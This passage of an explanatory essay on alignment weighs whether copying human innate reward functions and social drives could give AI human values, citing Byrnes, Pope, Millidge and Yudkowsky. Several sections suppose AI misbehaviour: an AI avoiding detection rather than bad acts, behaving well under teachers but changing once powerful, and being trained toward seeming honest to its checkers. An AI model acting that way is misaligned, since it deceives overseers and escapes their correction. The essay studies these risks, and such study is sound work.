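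Miller also points out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found a similar rise for helpful behaviour between the ages of 2 and 7. For personality, it falls slightly. He argues that if genes only set up a few rewards and experience then took over, heritability should fall as experience builds up.

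Byrnes expects the opposite, that two people with similar reward functions will become more alike as they get older. He imagines a woman called Alice whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, though he admits he doesn't know what kind of reward could do that. As a child she never hears such ideas, so she doesn't hold them. By 40 she has met many more people, read many more books and had time to find the views that suit her. Pope also denies that shard theory needs a blank slate. His starting guess is that genes explain about half of the variation in any trait, and he says the theory is about how genes do this.

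Religion is a difficult case, because it's hard to see how a reward for glucose or smiles could affect how often someone prays. Pope suggests on AXRP that innate circuits might respond to awe, perhaps by detecting a broad pattern of brain activity that goes with it. People whose circuits make awe more rewarding would then be more likely to become religious, or at least spiritual. He thinks culture has much more influence on which religion they follow. Nobody has found such a circuit, so this is only a possible explanation.

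Heritability can understate or overstate how much the innate reward function shapes values. It describes differences between people, so it can be low for a trait that genes build in everyone. Nearly all humans are born with ten fingers, and most of those with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. A universal liking for sweetness would hardly show up in heritability figures either. Genes can also affect values through the body or through other people's reactions. Tall people may come to love basketball because they are good at it, without any gene that makes basketball rewarding.

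Most twin studies also take place within a single culture, so they can't measure the influence of what everyone in that culture shares. In Gallup polls, support for same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s, while their genes hardly changed. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for, so the heritability of opinions on same-sex marriage could have been 0.4 at both times even though average support rose.

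Heritability is weak evidence about the length of the reward function, because even a single number, such as the strength of the reward for awe, could affect many of a person's values at once. The twin studies rule out a theory in which genes make no difference to values, but they are compatible with a short reward function that varies from person to person.

### Values made of words

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a larger role than Pope does. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people absorb from those around them much as a language model learns from text. He expects many of the details to be wrong but the main point to be right.

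Innate rewards, he says, are strong when people are hungry or cold, but give little guidance once they are comfortable. People then ask what they should do, and answer from what their culture has taught them about "should". Words such as "good" and "right" already have positive associations, so brains learn to reward whatever fits them. These associations also spread between neighbouring concepts. If someone approves of one policy and keeps hearing its supporters praise a second, unrelated one, they come to associate the two and start to like the second as well. This would explain why opinions on taxes and on guns often go together, even though neither implies the other.

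One reader objected that a person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress their friends, and that this drive is as basic as hunger. Millidge agreed that status brings innate rewards, but thinks people mostly pursue it through more complicated ideas. The reader also doubted that words matter so much, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another, and often struggle to say what they value. A dog that waits at the door for its owner seems to care about them without having a word for it.

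Miller comes close to the opposite view. He thinks most of the basic values an AI should respect are common to most mammals. He also rejects a sharp line between learned and innate. Evolution can leave out of the genome anything the environment reliably supplies. Lungs, for example, need air to develop properly, but nobody would say they learn their shape from it.

Miller and Millidge may partly have different values in mind, since a mother's love for her baby needs no culture but a belief in freedom of the press does. Millidge puts nearly all the information in the inequality's experience term, and most of it comes from language. Miller would say that experiences every child has, such as gravity and carers, shouldn't count as extra information, because the genome already relies on them.

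### Copying the drives into a machine

Even if the innate reward function doesn't determine values by itself, it might be the part worth copying. Byrnes hopes to build something like the human social drives into a future brain-like AI, because these drives lead many people to care about others and follow norms, and nobody has designed a machine reward function that does the same.

In December 2025 he called for a new field of "reward function design". He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He finds the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers who work on AI mostly study learning and ignore the hypothalamus.

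To show why the subject is hard, Byrnes points out that penalising a machine for doing something bad is the same reward function as penalising it for getting caught, although only the second sounds foolish. The penalty only follows when something detects the bad act. Human parents have this problem too, but a child's innate circuits also produce reward in response to the child's own thoughts, perhaps thousands of times a day, whether or not the parents find out. On Byrnes's theory of approval, just imagining a friend's disappointment can be unpleasant.

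Pope gives a more general argument on AXRP for imitating the way humans form values, comparing it to copying a painting. A photograph is more exact than a second painter's copy, but it lacks the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which may turn out to matter. The second painter will get many details wrong, but the copy will have brushstrokes and a smell. Since nobody has a full list of what matters in human values, Pope would rather copy the process that produces them. This argument works only if the copy follows the same process. A machine with a few human rewards but a very different way of learning could get the details of human values wrong and also lack the features that nobody thought to list.

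Byrnes says that nobody knows the right reward function, and that if none exists, it would be useful to find that out. He calls his account of the social drives armchair hypothesising that needs far more data, particularly wiring maps. He expects brain-like agents to be much harder to align than today's language models, but he recommends the work because he thinks companies will try to build such agents anyway.

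### The argument over the 7.5 MB

Scott Alexander made a similar proposal to Yudkowsky in their published conversation. When parents punish children for stealing, most children develop some real aversion to theft, though a few learn only not to get caught. Alexander asked why researchers couldn't work out how evolution achieved this and build AIs the same way.

Yudkowsky objected that current training methods couldn't produce a human-like mind. Evolution searched slowly through compact wiring instructions, whereas engineers directly adjust the connections of enormous networks. Human morality also reflects the conditions it evolved under, in which people dealt with one another repeatedly, had imperfect reputations, and kept getting better at deceiving and detecting deceit. He said that getting humans again would require rerunning something a lot like Earth, and he assumed that he and Alexander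 would both object morally to doing that to beings who can suffer.

Byrnes replies that programmers could write the 7.5 MB of wiring instructions themselves. This answers the point about training methods, but the code would still have to be written. Yudkowsky also said that nobody can explain how wiring instructions build empathy, and that even a correct explanation wouldn't solve the problems he sees. He expects several things to go wrong with an AI's values at once, so making one or even three of them go as they do in a child would not be enough.

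Yudkowsky and Byrnes also disagree about how much of social life is innate. Yudkowsky cited a puzzle with four cards that have a number on one side and a colour on the other. People do badly when asked which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has an even number, its back is red". They do much better when the rule is "if someone is drinking alcohol, they must be over 18". The usual explanation is that humans have an innate ability to detect cheats. Byrnes thinks the second rule is easier because everyone can guess it before hearing the end of the sentence. He predicted that people would do just as well at checking whether anyone has a hand on a hot stove, which involves no cheating.

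A reader tried this on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022. It failed the original puzzle in all ten attempts and solved the stove version in nine out of ten. The model has no evolved cheat detector, so familiar content can apparently help without one. But ten attempts are very few, and the model might have learned the pattern from text by people who do have a cheat detector. The result removes some of the support for one innate module but is little evidence for or against the others.

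### Body, childhood and peers

Even if someone wrote the code, the machine would still lack much of what shapes a person, starting with a body. In Byrnes's sketch, sympathy depends on a thought assessor that learned from the observer's own distress. A machine that had never felt anything like pain would have no examples for training that assessor. Engineers would have to give the machine some version of pain, which might be cruel, or use a different training signal, in which case the result would no longer be a copy. Less obvious features of the body may matter too. One of Wentworth's readers thought their values would have been different if adolescence had lasted two days instead of five years.

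A good childhood might also help less than expected, because an AI that behaved well among its teachers might change once it had new surroundings and more power, even with exactly human drives. Byrnes contrasts two accounts of how people get their adult character. Either children learn values from rewards and punishments and keep them for life, or people keep adjusting to whatever suits their innate rewards in their current surroundings. He thinks the evidence mostly favours the second account. He cites twin studies in which parents have little lasting effect, changes of view across whole cultures, and adults who slip back into childhood roles when they visit their parents for the holidays.

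An AI's surroundings would be unlike a child's in any case. Children grow up among people of roughly their own strength and intelligence, who can refuse to play with them. They need other people's goodwill, and other people can usually stop them from doing too much harm. An AI with thousands of identical copies might get all the company and approval it wanted from them. Plenty of kings and dictators started out with ordinary human drives, so history gives little reason to trust such drives in someone who no longer needs anybody's cooperation.

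### People who lack sympathy, and errors in a copy

Human drives differ from person to person, so a project to copy them has to choose whose drives to copy. By common estimates, about 1% of adults are psychopaths, who feel little sympathy or remorse. Psychopaths have nearly the same genome as everyone else, and most grew up among people who could feel sympathy. Alexander's child who learns only "don't get caught" may have been a psychopath.

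In the one-line rule for sympathy, `reward + A*arousal*friend*feeling_guess`, setting A to zero would remove both sympathy and the wish for approval. Making `friend` negative for everyone would make a machine enjoy other people's misery. Nobody knows whether psychopathy comes from such a simple change. But if Byrnes's sketch is roughly right, a copy could match the human reward function almost everywhere and still be dangerous.

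Suppose engineers copied all 320,000 bits of a thousand-line reward function and each bit had a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong. The copy would be perfect only about 4 per cent of the time. Most single errors would be harmless, perhaps slightly raising the reward for salt, but one that flipped a plus sign to a minus could reverse what the machine seeks from people.

People's genomes differ at millions of places, yet most people still care about somebody, which suggests that human drives tolerate many small genetic changes. This is only somewhat encouraging, because selection has been removing the worst variants for a very long time, and the mistakes engineers make won't have gone through that process. Faults in a person's drives also do limited damage because individual humans have limited power. For example, someone whose sympathy extends to dolls might buy too many of them, while a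 very capable machine with the same fault might try to fill most of the world with contented dolls.

One participant in these debates credits Turner with the more hopeful argument that if simple functions of sense data, together with culture, can give rise to human values, then many other simple functions probably could too. An exact copy would then be unnecessary. But the human case alone doesn't show how many other functions would work. There are about 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ reward functions of that length, and our only examples are those evolution has produced in animals and across the range of human variation. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't acquire human values, although its reward function is presumably much closer to ours than a random one would be.

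### Knowing human values and having them

Millidge argues in *Computational anatomy of human values* that an AI may not need a copy of the innate drives, because it can learn about human values from what people write. If people get most of their values from language, a model trained on the same language should form similar concepts, and he considers this the easiest part of the problem. In 2023 he already thought GPT-4 had a sophisticated grasp of the nuances of human values. He also sees an advantage in leaving out the innate rewards, since they often conflict with the values people profess, and an AI without them could follow those values instead of imitating how people behave.

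Millidge accepts that knowing someone's values is different from sharing them. A con artist, for example, needs to understand what a victim cares about. Once an AI has learned the relevant concepts, he says, it must still be trained to pursue them, which he considers the most uncertain part, and the concepts must hold up when the AI or someone else searches hard for loopholes. People seem to come to care about concepts that bring reward, and he counts this as some evidence that training can make an AI pursue the concepts it has learned. But he concedes that the human system may include something that machines lack. If the missing part is a set of social drives, his proposal leads back to Byrnes's.

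There is some evidence that pretraining affects a model's preferences as well as its knowledge. In 2025 Brian Christian and colleagues had reward models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data, so the difference presumably came from pretraining. One-word answers are a very crude test, and the scores don't show what a model would do if it had to give something up for love or freedom.

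Byrnes has suggested a way to attach a reward to a learned concept, though he calls it a lousy one. An AI would watch many YouTube videos, and people would mark the moments that showed human flourishing. These labels would train a thought assessor, and the AI would get a reward whenever its thoughts activated that assessor. A critic replied that nobody would be able to tell if the assessor went wrong in situations unlike the videos, a worry Byrnes shares.

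Part of the difficulty is that shared culture makes short descriptions possible for unwanted values as well as wanted ones. If 20 bits are enough to pick out "honest" from a million concepts, a different 20 bits can pick out "seems honest to whoever is checking". Ordinary training would nearly always reward the two equally, because the people giving the reward can only judge by what seems honest to them.
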